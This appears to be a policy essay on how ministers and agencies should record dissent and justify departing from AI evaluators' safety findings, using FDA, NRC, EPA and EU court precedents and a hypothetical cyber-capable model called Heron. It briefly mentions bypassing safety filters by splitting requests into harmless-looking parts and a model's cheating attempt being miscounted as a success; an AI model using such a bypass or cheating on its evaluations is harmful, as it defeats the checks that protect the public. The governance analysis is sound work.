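The duty to put disagreement in writing also makes it easier to follow an evaluator's finding than to depart from it, so an official with a good reason to depart may not bother. This bias does little harm when the finding is a count of what a model did, but more when it includes a view about acceptable risk.

### The developer who contests it

A developer knows its model better than anyone and stands to lose the most from a bad finding. If it replies in writing instead of phoning a minister, the evaluator can respond to what it said. For example, anyone with Amazon's report can check Anthropic's published comparison of Fable with other models, but it is much harder to check what the company's engineers told officials in Washington.

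Under the FRONTIER Act's duty to respond to an IVO's recommendations, a developer could describe the steps it was taking without saying whether it accepted the finding behind them. A better rule would require the developer to accept or contest each finding, with one line being enough for each finding it accepts.

A senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who reviews a decision must rely on what is already in the file, under a rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Internal agency review of decisions*. If a company brings new information, the matter goes back to the lower level for re-evaluation. The FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), the procedure for staff at its drug centre, treats even a new analysis of old data as new information.

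Under such a rule, Heron's developer could not save its best evidence for the minister, the person least able to judge it. The minister would have to send a new test of the filters to the evaluator first. The same would apply if a developer rescored the evaluator's own runs. Rescoring matters because a different scoring rule can greatly change a result, as it did in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The main drawback of requiring written disagreement is that a large company can write far more than a small institute can read. Limiting the length and allowing each side only one reply before the decision would both help.

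### A minority among the evaluators

A committee's finding may not show that the vote was close. The EU's scientific panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A qualified alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 members. If only 30 suspected that a model was dangerous, the panel could not send an alert.

The regulation does not provide for recording minority opinions, whether the panel votes for or against an alert. The panel could add such a provision to its rules of procedure, but only with the agreement of its secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's research centre. The AI Office, which receives the alerts, therefore has a say in whether it also receives minority opinions.

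The topics the panel covers make disagreement likely. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* mentions a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on incidents in which people lost control of models and on self-improving AI. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If 25 members thought an incident deserved a warning and the panel sent none, the AI Office would benefit from knowing their reasons.

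The panel evaluating AI models could copy a rule from the FDA's drug centre. In serious disputes, the centre's director can appoint a small review panel, and if its members can't agree, their report "should reflect the differing opinions of the panel". An official who reads such a report learns how sure the experts are. The official also learns more from a unanimous report, because the members had an easy way to dissent.

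A minister who wants to release Heron for political reasons can use a single dissenter to justify the decision, and the developer will quote that person. The report should therefore state how many evaluators took each side, and the dissenters should identify the step in the argument that they reject. One tester may think the evaluator counted a failed run as a success, while another may accept the count but think the filters will hold.

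### Staff whose superiors overrule them

Staff inside an agency usually have the least power of the four and the most to fear from speaking up. The FDA has a rule for them, 21 CFR 10.70, which covers the file on every significant decision the agency makes. According to the text on FindLaw, the file must contain the recommendations of the individual employees who handled the matter and must show significant differences of opinion and how they were resolved. An employee who works on a matter may add a signed and dated memorandum of their own views, which nobody may alter or remove once it is complete. Documents outside the file, such as a private note saved for a later inquiry, have no status or effect.

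Under an older FDA procedure, since replaced, these written views accompanied the decision up the chain of supervisors, so the official at the top could hardly claim not to have known about them. Under the current procedure, the decision-maker writes a memorandum explaining how they considered any differences of opinion. If a dispute goes to formal appeal, the manager who decides the appeal should also sign the regulatory decision. This is a good rule for AI releases because it would prevent a senior official from ordering a subordinate to clear Heron and leaving the subordinate's name on the approval.

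The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, has a fuller process. Under its directive (NRC, 2023), an employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion" against an established agency position. A separate process covers positions still in draft. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the opinion. One member comes from a list that the dissenter may supply, and as far as possible no panel member helped to form the disputed position.

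The panel begins by writing a short summary of the issues and asking the dissenter to agree to it, so that it doesn't spend two months answering the wrong question. It then reports to a senior manager, who need not follow its conclusions but must send the dissenter a written decision with reasons. Employees may appeal the decision, but contractors may not. Dissenters can't veto the outcome, and must still carry out the work they are given even if they disagree with it.

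The process can also correct an agency that has been too strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes five violations that NRC inspectors identified at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska in 2017. An NRC employee filed a differing opinion contesting the violations, and the review panel agreed that the agency lacked justification for its actions. In a case about another plant, a different panel had upheld a complaint that the NRC had improperly dismissed safety concerns.

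These rules preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when a manager summarises a report for a minister. They also take up the time of senior experts, whom an AI testing institute may need to evaluate the next model.

### What a useful record contains

A record of disagreement is useful if someone who wasn't involved can tell what the dispute was about and what would settle it. It should begin by quoting the disputed finding from the evaluator's report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks dissenters to cite the document that states the agency's position, which makes it harder for them to attack a claim the agency never made.

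It should then state the type of disagreement. For its most serious appeals, the FDA's drug centre asks whether the dispute concerns the interpretation of data, the method or a judgement. The minister needs to know this to decide what to do next. She can ask for a disputed test to be repeated, but more testing cannot settle whether Heron's benefits to defenders justify some chance of a blackout.

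The record should give the evidence, the evaluators' reply to it, and the author's name, qualifications and interests. The NRC, by contrast, tells its panels to ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. That works because its panels consist of experts who can judge an argument directly. A minister can't do that, so she needs the kind of indirect evidence that Goldman listed. Evaluators should still answer an objection from a junior analyst who lacks a doctorate.

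Finally, the official should state in the record when they will review the decision. Models, safeguards and attack methods change within weeks, so a reason that was sound at first may be wrong two months later.

Suppose that the evaluator goes beyond its count of 4 working attacks in 20 runs with Heron's filters off. It concludes that a public release would put such attacks within reach of ordinary criminals. The minister's department wants to release the model with its filters on. Its record might read like this:

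| Entry | The department's record on Heron |
|---|---|
| Finding in dispute | We accept the 4 successes in 20 runs. We dispute the conclusion that ordinary criminals could carry out such attacks after release. |
| Type of disagreement | Judgement: what a test without filters shows about a product with filters. |
| Evidence | An outside team made 60 attempts to get working attack code past the filters. All of them failed. |
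| Author and interests | The department's head of cyber security, who tested corporate networks for eight years and has no ties to the developer. The developer paid the outside team. |
| Evaluator's reply | The 60 failures are genuine, but the team never tried splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. We stand by our conclusion. One of our five testers dissents. |
| When to revisit | If anyone gets working attack code past the filters, if the developer changes them, or after 90 days in any case. |

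The file would also hold three shorter statements. The developer accepts the count but disputes the conclusion, for the same reason as the department. The dissenting tester believes all four successes used a single software flaw, which the manufacturer has since fixed. An analyst in the department wanted to limit Heron to network defenders for its first two months, and her director overruled her.

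A reader can now see how strong the department's case is. If the 60 attempts were independent, they show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 5%. An attacker with a 4% success rate would have an even chance of getting through at least once in 17 attempts. The evaluator's point about splitting requests is also serious, and the department has not answered it. The minister might still be right to release Heron, but she would do well to order that extra test first.

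The record also shows that she relied mainly on the filters, so she need not reconsider her decision if the dissenting tester turns out to be wrong about the software flaw. If somebody gets past the filters by splitting a request, her main reason no longer holds, and the record's terms require her to reconsider.

### Delay, empty forms and defensive writing

The NRC's experience shows that a dispute procedure can be far too slow for AI. Its target for resolving a differing professional opinion used to be 135 business days, or about six months. The US executive order gives the government at most 30 days with a model.

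In March 2026 the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It now ranks each dispute by its importance to safety, and the staff assigned to a dispute work on nothing else until they finish reviewing it. In two trials of the process for draft positions, the agency averaged 7.5 business days, down from 59. Two trials are little evidence, and the NRC often missed its old targets. Even 21 business days would use nearly all of the government's 30 days.

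The FDA's urgent route is also too slow. The time limits for accepting an appeal, appointing a panel, reviewing the dispute and deciding it total about 50 business days, although the director of the drug centre can shorten the review.

Recording a disagreement takes much less time than resolving it. The department could write its record on Heron in a day or two, and the evaluator could reply in another. An AI law could require both before the release and leave any panel review until afterwards, giving the panel power to reopen the decision. Such disputes may also be rare. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and at most about ten of them go through either of its formal processes.

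Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A minister could write that she had carefully considered the evaluator's views and was satisfied that the benefits outweighed the risks, and she could write the same about any model. The NRC requires enough detail for an independent reader to understand the basis of a decision, and its agreed summary of the issues stops a manager from answering an easier question than the one the dissenter asked. On Heron, the evaluator could approve the wording of the disputed finding before the minister replied to it. She could still give a poor reason, but because she would be replying to a specific point, readers would see that it was poor.

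People also write differently when they expect investigators to read their words after a disaster. An evaluator might attach a warning to every model, and an analyst might file dissents to protect themselves from blame. The NRC makes this a little harder by asking dissenters to assess what will happen if the agency rejects their view and to propose alternatives. The small number of cases suggests that NRC staff don't file dissents lightly.

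Another possible explanation for that number is that people are afraid to dissent. The FDA's drug centre warns its managers that staff may be reluctant to contradict leaders, and both agencies forbid retaliation. The NRC also lets a manager submit an opinion for someone who wants to stay anonymous, but it can't guarantee anonymity. In a testing institute with a few dozen specialists, colleagues might guess who it was. A low count of dissents is therefore poor evidence that everyone agrees.

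### Dangerous details and the classified annex

A good record on Heron would help attackers if it explained how to get past the filters. The usual answer is to split the record into a classified annex and a public summary. The annex would hold the prompts, the attack code, the software affected and any intelligence about who might use the attack. The summary would name the model and the evaluator, state the finding in general terms, and say who disagreed and on what type of question, who made the decision, and when they will review it. The evaluator's remark about splitting requests, in the table above, would move to the annex because it points to an untested weakness. The summary could say that the outside team had not tried one method.

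The NRC already does something similar, keeping classified records of differing opinions in a separate system. A dissenter can ask the agency to consider publishing the file when the case closes, with redactions if necessary. If a case stays secret, a summary still goes to the commissioners' assistants, so the agency's leaders learn that somebody disagreed.

This arrangement protects technical detail reasonably well, but the public can't check whether the summary matches the annex. The official who decides what to classify may be the same one who departed from the evaluators' advice, which gives her an obvious motive to put the embarrassing parts of the record in the annex. Outside researchers without security clearance can't read the annex, so they can't answer the arguments in it. Attackers may also learn from even a careful summary that a weakness exists and is worth looking for.

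Two additions would make it harder for one official to hide a disagreement, though neither would satisfy somebody who distrusts the whole government. The dissenter could have the right to approve the public summary of their own view, as the NRC asks its dissenters to agree to the summary of issues. A committee of legislators with clearance could also read every annex and say publicly whether the summary was fair.

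### Blocking a model that evaluators cleared

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must explain any important difference between its limit and the one its scientists recommended, whether its limit is looser or stricter. AI law could impose the same duty, so that a minister who blocked Heron after a clean finding would also have to write down why.

There are some arguments for asking less of an official who blocks a model despite a clean finding. Such a finding is often weak evidence of safety, so she may be contradicting little evidence. She may also have to act within hours, and a model that attackers have already copied can't be recalled. Whether wrongly blocking a model does as much harm as wrongly releasing one is a separate question, which affects how much evidence she should need.

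These are good reasons to let her write later and to accept weaker evidence from her, but not to let her write nothing. An unexplained block leaves the developer guessing what to fix, as Anthropic said Lutnick's letter did in June. If CAISI had already found Fable's safeguards strong by then, a duty to explain would have required Lutnick to say what he thought CAISI had missed.

An unequal duty would also push decisions towards the option that requires less paperwork. If a busy minister had to write three pages to block a model and nothing to release it, they would release it. A legislature that wants to favour caution can do so openly by setting a lower standard of evidence for blocking.

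A workable rule would let the minister block a model at once, but the block would lapse if she did not file her record within seven days. If she blocked Heron because of intelligence that a hostile group was waiting to use it, she might state in her public summary only that she had relied on information the evaluator had not seen. Even from that brief statement, the developer would learn that better filters alone might not get the block lifted.

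## What counts as an adequate reason to depart from the findings

A minister can complete the record on Heron and still give a bad reason for releasing it. For decades, judges in Europe and the US have distinguished good reasons from bad ones when officials went against scientists. Those cases concerned antibiotics, smog, fish and nuclear waste, and each depended on its own statute, so none settles how a court would treat a decision about an AI model. But lawyers on both sides would probably start from them.

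### Answering scientists on their own level

In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers, banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. The ministers feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined one of the drugs, virginiamycin, and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. Pfizer, the only company that made virginiamycin, sued.

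The EU's Court of First Instance ruled in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) that the Council could reject a scientific committee's opinion if it gave specific reasons of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. The Council had relied on reports by other expert bodies and on parts of the committee's own analysis, while rejecting the committee's conclusion. The court accepted this and ruled against Pfizer.

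On the same day, the court decided *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a companion case about another of the drugs, bacitracin zinc. The court said that experts assess how likely and how serious the harm is, and the political institutions decide how much risk society should accept. The institutions may act before anyone has proved the harm, but the available science must adequately support their concern, and they may not insist on zero risk. The Council had banned bacitracin zinc without first getting the committee's opinion. The court let the ban stand, but said that institutions may skip this step only in exceptional circumstances and with other guarantees of scientific objectivity.

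Under these rules, Heron's minister could not reject the evaluator's finding on the basis of an assurance from the developer's engineers that the filters were good. She would need something the evaluator would recognise as an answer, such as a test of the filters that reported its method and counts. But a European court would not check whether her answer was the best one. In *Alpharma*, the judges said they would intervene only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion. In practice, the *Pfizer* test is therefore stricter about the kind of reason an official gives than about whether the reason is right.

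It is uncertain how far the test applies under the EU AI Act. In Pfizer's case, the animal nutrition committee had studied the evidence before giving its opinion, while a qualified alert may report only a suspicion. A court might reasonably require less justification from the Commission for doubting a suspicion. If the Commission appointed experts to test a model and then rejected their results, the case would be much more like Pfizer's.

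### Disagreement about science and disagreement about policy

Two D.C. Circuit decisions show what counts as an adequate explanation when the EPA departs from its air-quality committee's recommendations.

In *American Farm Bureau v. EPA* (2009), the judges reviewed the EPA's decision to keep its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, although the committee and the agency's own staff had supported a lower one. The committee and staff pointed to studies of eight Canadian cities, Phoenix and Santa Clara County in California, where short-term exposure harmed people even though the annual average was below 15. The EPA did not dispute these results, but replied only that it was "more appropriate" to use them to set the daily limit. The judges held that this did not explain why the studies were irrelevant to the annual limit, especially as the agency had used short-term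 studies to set that limit in 1997. They sent the limit back to the agency. Legal Planet's *The Importance of Outside Advisors and Career Staff* (2009) noted how often the judges mentioned that the staff had agreed with the committee.

The EPA did better in *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013). Twenty-three scientists on the committee's ozone panel had unanimously recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, and the agency chose 0.075. The judges held that the EPA had to give a sound scientific reason if it rejected the committee's science. If it accepted the science but wanted a different balance between protecting health and avoiding overregulation, it could explain its policy, and the court would defer to the agency.

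The committee had never made clear why it chose 0.070. It might have made a scientific judgment that ozone was likely to harm people at that level, or a policy judgment that the margin of safety should be wider. The judges couldn't tell which and assumed it was policy, so the EPA won. If the committee had stated that harm was likely at 0.070, the agency's general remarks about uncertainty would not have been enough to justify departing from its advice.

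This ruling is hard on scientists, because an agency benefits when its advisers write vaguely. It also separates science from policy more neatly than may be possible. The Environmental Petitioners (2013) asked the court to rehear the case and disputed that deciding whether a health effect is "adverse" is a policy question. They were partly right, because a doctor knows more than an official about how badly a given loss of lung function affects a child with asthma, but has no special knowledge of how much the country should give up to prevent it.

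The ruling did leave the EPA free to choose a stricter limit. Lazarus (2013) saw nothing in it to suggest that the court would have rejected a limit of 0.070. In the same judgment, the EPA lost on a separate ozone limit meant mainly to protect vegetation. It had copied the limit for human health, and the judges held that it had not properly determined what level of ozone would protect public welfare.

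An AI evaluator can avoid the committee's mistake by saying what each conclusion rests on. If the evaluator writes only that Heron "should not be released", the minister can treat this as a view about acceptable risk and override it with a policy reason. If the evaluator instead predicts that criminals with little training will probably be able to use Heron to attack power stations, the minister would need evidence that they probably won't be able to.

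### Rejecting an expert at one's own risk

The Supreme Court described a different kind of pressure on officials in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had advised the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams, to keep two reservoirs above a minimum water level to protect endangered fish. Ranchers and irrigation districts who wanted the water sued the Service over its advice. The government replied that the Service's role was only advisory because the Bureau made the final decision.

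The court disagreed. The Bureau was technically free to reject the opinion, but it would have had to justify doing so on questions about fish that lay outside its expertise. If it was wrong and the water project killed protected fish, the agency and its employees could face heavy penalties. An agency that followed the Service's conditions was protected from those penalties. The government admitted that agencies very rarely went ahead with an action the Service had found likely to jeopardise a species.

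An official who released Heron against an evaluator's warning would face no comparable risk under the US laws and bills discussed earlier. A legislature could create such a risk for the developer, for instance by protecting it from some lawsuits only if it follows the evaluator's conditions. This would make departures rarer without forbidding them, but it would also discourage well-founded ones. A developer with strong evidence that an evaluator was wrong might still follow the finding to keep its legal protection.

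The ranchers won the right to challenge the Service's opinion itself because it so strongly affected what the Bureau did. If the NSA's recommendations under the American AI Security Act settled whether Heron could go on sale, the same reasoning would give its developer a good argument that a court should be able to review them.

### Whose expertise a court defers to

American judges defer heavily to agencies on technical matters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radioactivity, while admitting that this was uncertain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". Predictions about what a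 new AI model will enable people to do are of this kind.

In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam when new reports suggested that the dam would harm fish more than the Corps had expected. The Corps had its specialists examine the reports and decided that it did not need a new environmental study. The Supreme Court held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds the other side more persuasive.

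The Supreme Court set out the limits of deference in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about a cancelled rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. A court will overturn a decision if the agency relied on a factor that Congress did not allow it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by a difference of opinion or the agency's expertise. Officials who cite "substantial uncertainty" must explain what evidence they have and how it leads to their decision.

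In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a separate rule, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. It did so because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, requires judges to decide questions of law themselves. The same Act sets a much more forgiving standard for an agency's findings of fact and policy choices, so *Loper Bright* did not change how courts review them.

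The D.C. Circuit applied both rules in June 2026, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*. In 2024 the EPA had lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms. The judges decided for themselves whether the Clean Air Act let the EPA revise the limit ahead of its five-year schedule, but gave the agency an "extreme degree of deference" on what the scientific studies meant. In a case about Heron under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would likewise decide without deference what "not publicly available" means, but would defer to officials on whether Heron's attack code would work on a real power station.

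It is less clear which officials deserve that deference when the Commerce Secretary rejects a finding by CAISI. The government's lawyers would say that the Secretary speaks for the department, because Congress normally gives the power to decide to a department's head and courts respect that. But the deference in *Baltimore Gas* and *Marsh* rests on expertise, and much of the Commerce Department's expertise on frontier models is in CAISI. A Secretary who overrules CAISI on a technical point, without the support of other qualified people, is asking a judge to defer to expertise the Secretary lacks. After *American Farm Bureau*, the judge would at least consider CAISI's analysis when deciding whether the Secretary had dealt with the evidence. On a question of policy, the Secretary would not need any expert's agreement.

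### New evidence

A departure is easiest to defend when it is based on relevant evidence that the evaluator did not have. In the *Kentucky* case, the EPA had kept the limit at 12 in 2020 and later had to justify changing it. It cited studies published since the earlier review, including one in which the average exposure was only 9.3 micrograms. It also cited the committee's unanimous view that 12 was too high and its own reassessment of the older studies. The judges accepted the explanation.

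New evidence has to bear on the finding the official rejects. Suppose the minister learns that the manufacturer has fixed the flaw used in all four of Heron's successful attacks. This weakens the conclusion that Heron can attack power stations today. Heron might still find another flaw, and the evaluator could test this by running the model against the repaired software. The minister would have a much stronger reason to reject the finding if the new run produced no working attacks.

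Courts judge a decision by what the official knew, or should have known, at the time. In *American Farm Bureau*, the judges refused to consider an argument that the EPA first made in court. They also refused to read a letter the committee sent after the head of the agency signed the rule. If the minister releases Heron and a good test of the filters arrives a month later, she was lucky, but the test doesn't strengthen her original reason, though she can use it to support a new decision.

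### A fault in the test

An official can also depart from a finding because the evaluator's method was faulty. Errors found in two well-known AI benchmarks show that even careful testers make large mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. Earlier that year OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

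The two percentages are not comparable because Epoch's figure covers the whole benchmark, while OpenAI's covers only problems it chose because they already looked suspicious. Those 138 problems make up 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, so the 82 flawed ones are about 16% of the whole set. A capable model could have lost as much as 16 percentage points because of bad tests. If a law had required a safety review for every model that scored above 85%, a model that should have scored 95% could have gone without one.

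A test of hacking ability can have the same faults as these two benchmarks, which don't measure danger. The official must show that the fault affects the conclusion. If the evaluator's script rejected some attacks that worked, Heron is more dangerous than the finding suggests, and the fault is no reason to release it. If the script wrongly counted three of the four successes, the success rate falls from 20% to 5%. The minister could then dispute how often Heron succeeds, but not its ability to write a working attack, because one attack still worked.

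A small sample can also justify caution about a finding. In *Mississippi*, the EPA had a laboratory study in which thirty volunteers breathed ozone at 0.060 parts per million, and at most six of them lost a harmful amount of lung function. The agency decided it could not generalise from so few people to the whole country, and the court found this rational. One of the committee's advisers had called the amount of data "pitiful". The EPA had also reanalysed the study with a different statistical model from its author's, which it could defend because members of the committee had approved of the method.

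A minister's staff may likewise rescore an evaluator's runs, but they should say which rule they changed and why, and get a qualified person to check the result. Both benchmark corrections came from people with the skill to examine the problems one by one. OpenAI has an interest in how its models score on a coding benchmark, but that interest matters less when outsiders can inspect the flawed tests.

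Judges disagree about how fully an agency must explain its methods. In *San Luis & Delta-Mendota Water v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2014), the Fish and Wildlife Service had based limits on water flow in California partly on raw counts of fish caught at pumping stations, without adjusting for the size of the fish population. Most of the judges upheld the limits, but one wrote separately that he would not defer to the agency on this point because it had not explained why it used the raw counts. He seems to have the better argument, since courts defer to experts because experts can explain choices that laypeople could not have made.

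### Conflict between qualified evaluators

If UK AISI flags Heron and CAISI clears it, the minister cannot follow both. *Marsh* suggests that she may choose the evaluator she finds more convincing, as long as it is qualified and its opinion is reasonable. She should first check that the two bodies tested the same version of Heron under similar conditions, because if only one of them left the filters on, both findings may be right.

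She may also need more time. In *Commission of the European Communities v CEVA Santé Animale SA* (2005), two drug companies demanded compensation because the Commission had delayed a decision about progesterone, a hormone used in farm animals. vLex's *Public Health* describes rules meant to base such decisions on a single high-quality scientific judgement, but two committees had disagreed and new information kept arriving. The European Court of Justice held that the Commission needed enough discretion and time to have the science re-examined. Release decisions are made faster, but the same idea would support a short delay so that the two institutes could run each other's tests.

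When the law has already chosen the expert, another expert's disagreement is not by itself an adequate reason to depart from the findings. After the mad cow disease crisis, France kept out British beef because its food agency still saw a risk, although the EU's scientific committee did not share its concerns. *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation* treats the resulting case, *Commission v France* (2001), as a conflict between national and European scientific authorities. France lost because EU law had harmonised the rules, and a member state could not simply follow its own agency. Similarly, if a statute named CAISI as the evaluator, an official could use a contrary report from UK AISI as evidence that CAISI had missed something, but could not just adopt UK AISI's findings in place of CAISI's.

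Officials can choose experts who already agree with them, so an expert's change of mind after seeing new evidence is more persuasive than the number of votes. In 2020, the EPA's committee could not agree on whether to lower the limit for fine particles, and the agency sided with the members who wanted to keep it. By the 2024 decision, most of the members were new, and the committee unanimously supported a lower limit. The new government could have picked people who agreed with it, but one of the two members who served on both committees had switched from supporting the old limit to opposing it after seeing the newer evidence.

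### Questions the evaluators cannot answer

Some reasons for departing don't dispute the evaluator's finding. The minister might accept that Heron can attack power stations, but know from the energy ministry that every station in the country has disconnected the software in question from the internet. Or she might have to decide whether blocking Heron would breach a treaty. The evaluators have no special competence on either point, so she needs people who do, such as power engineers or lawyers, rather than a better hacking test.

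A minister can also accept everything in the evaluator's report but be willing to take more risk. In *Alpharma* and *Mississippi*, the judges left this choice to public authorities. She could write that the finding is probably right, that a serious attack is possible but unlikely, and that the help Heron would give hospitals and banks in defending their networks is worth the danger. She must act within the law, so if Parliament had told her to prevent any foreseeable risk to the electricity supply, she could not weigh that risk against other benefits.

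Her tolerance for risk should also be consistent. If she blocked a similar model last month for a smaller danger, she must explain what changed. She also should not demand that a model's safeguards be impossible to bypass, because a company can never prove that no bypass exists. If American officials really demanded this before Fable returned, as press accounts suggested in June, they were asking for zero risk, which the judges in *Alpharma* rejected as a basis for action.

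A regulator may be more or less cautious than its experts. The EU banned the antibiotics because its ministers were more cautious than the committee, while the EPA chose its ozone limit because it accepted more risk than its scientists did. In 2003 the European Court of Justice considered Italy's suspension of foods made from genetically modified maize, a case discussed in *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*. Under the EU rules of the time, a country could suspend a food only if it had detailed grounds based on new information or a reassessment of the existing evidence. General unease about the technology was not enough. The minister may likewise block Heron out of caution, but she still has to say what she fears and why it could happen.

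### Reasons that fail

An official who writes only that the evaluator's approach is less "appropriate" than her own, as the EPA did in *American Farm Bureau*, has restated her conclusion without giving a reason for it. Writing only that the evidence is uncertain is not much better, because nearly all findings about frontier models are uncertain and she could ignore any of them on that ground. She should say what is uncertain, which way the error might go, and why that supports her decision.

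Commercial timing is a poor reason too. Pfizer and Alpharma asked for the antibiotics ban to be suspended until the court had ruled, but the court's president refused. The European Court of Justice's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) summarized his view that economic interests cannot outweigh the protection of public health. American law is sometimes stricter. In *Kentucky*, the judges held that the EPA could not consider costs at all when it set the limit. An AI statute could let officials weigh economic benefits, as the FRONTIER Act does in its definition of acceptable mitigation. The minister could then consider what hospitals would lose if Heron came out three months late, but not the developer's wish to launch before a rival, because that wish doesn't affect the model's dangers or benefits.

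The third kind of bad reason is a political preference presented as a scientific judgment. A minister who wants her country to lead in AI may say so and defend that aim to voters. If she instead writes that the evaluator's tests were unreliable, when her staff found no fault in them, she misleads everyone who reads the record. Under *Mississippi*, that reason would also be harder to defend, because a court would look for a scientific basis and find none.

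But a sound reason is still sound when the motive behind it is political. In *Kentucky*, several states argued that the EPA had really tightened the limit to promote environmental justice and fight climate change, because President Biden had ordered the review. The judges found that the agency's record rested on evidence about health and ruled against the states. The next administration tried to remove the limit without writing a new rule. In November 2025, the EPA told the court that its own rule was unlawful and asked the judges to strike it down. They refused, so a government that wants a different limit will have to go through the normal process and give reasons.

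### When the evidence is secret or the power is exempt

The discussion so far applies only when a judge can hear the case and read the reasons, which is often not possible for national security decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company that receives a letter under that law, like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic, therefore can't ask a court to apply the *State Farm* tests to the letter.

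The company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made the second argument after the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it in 2022 because such a company must show that officials violated a clear and specific command in the statute. Anthropic might have argued that letting a foreigner use a chatbot is not an export. In an ordinary case after *Loper Bright*, judges would decide that question for themselves. Here, they would probably have asked only whether Lutnick's reading was plainly wrong. They would not have asked whether Amazon's finding justified taking Fable offline, or whether CAISI agreed with it.

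Secret evidence is a separate problem, which courts have partly solved. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the Constitution still entitled Ralls to a fair procedure. The government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the decision, but could withhold the classified evidence. An AI developer that had already released a model could make a similar claim, and its engineers might expose a mistake even if they saw only the unclassified evidence.

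Judges can also read secret evidence in private, which would at least show whether an evaluator had made the finding that an official cites. But a judge reading alone is like Goldman's novice, and she hears from only one of the experts. She would probably not notice if the testers had counted a cheating attempt as a success. British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party. In a case about an AI model, the advocate would also need a technical adviser with clearance, and few people who could do that job have never worked for the government or a developer.

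The European Court of Justice went further in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen on suspicion of supporting terrorism. It held in 2013 that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid basis in fact. If the authorities will not share their evidence with the court, the judges must decide without it. If the same rule applied to AI models, the EU would have to defend a secret reason for banning a model in the same way as a public one, or lose the case.

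Where no court can review the decision, a tester with security clearance can still check part of the reasoning behind it. If the minister blocks Heron because of an intelligence report about a hostile group, she can show the report to a cleared tester who worked on the finding and ask whether it changes the conclusion. The tester cannot judge how reliable the spy behind the report is, but can tell her whether the group has the computers and skills to use Heron as she fears. The tester can also record any disagreement in the classified file for the next official who reads it.

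## When departing from the findings improves the decision

A court may accept a minister's reasons for departing from a finding even when following it would have been better. To judge whether a departure is likely to improve the decision, the minister needs to consider how often the evaluator is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Simple arithmetic helps, though she will have to guess several of the numbers.

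### The cut-off for holding a model back

Heron's minister can make two mistakes. She can hold back a safe model, which deprives the public of benefits worth C, or release a dangerous one, which causes an average loss of L. That average includes dangerous models that happen to do no harm.

Let *p* be the probability that Heron is dangerous in the form its developer wants to release. The expected loss is *p* × L from releasing it and (1 − *p*) × C from holding it back. She should hold it back if the first is larger, that is, if the odds of danger, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed C/L.

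If releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as holding back a safe one, holding a model back is the better decision when the odds that it is dangerous are above 1 to 20, a probability of about 4.8%. The figure of 20 is invented for illustration. The minister and the legislature should choose the real one, because it depends on how much risk is acceptable.

### What a flag and a clean result are worth

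Suppose that the evaluator's test flags 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of safe ones (its specificity), and that 10% of models like Heron are dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 47% chance of being dangerous (80 in 170). Of the 830 models that the test clears, 20 are dangerous, or 2.4%.

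The minister can reach the same answers by multiplying the odds of danger before the test by the result's likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which dangerous models get that result divided by the rate at which safe models do. For a flag, the ratio is sensitivity/(1 − specificity), or 0.8/0.1 = 8, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9. For a clean result, it is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, or 0.2/0.9, which lowers the odds from 1:9 to 2:81.

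After a flag, the odds that Heron is dangerous are about 18 times the cut-off. To release it anyway, the minister needs independent evidence that is about 18 times as likely if Heron is safe as if it is dangerous. After a clean result, the odds are about half the cut-off, so evidence that is about twice as likely if Heron is dangerous as if it is safe is enough to block it.

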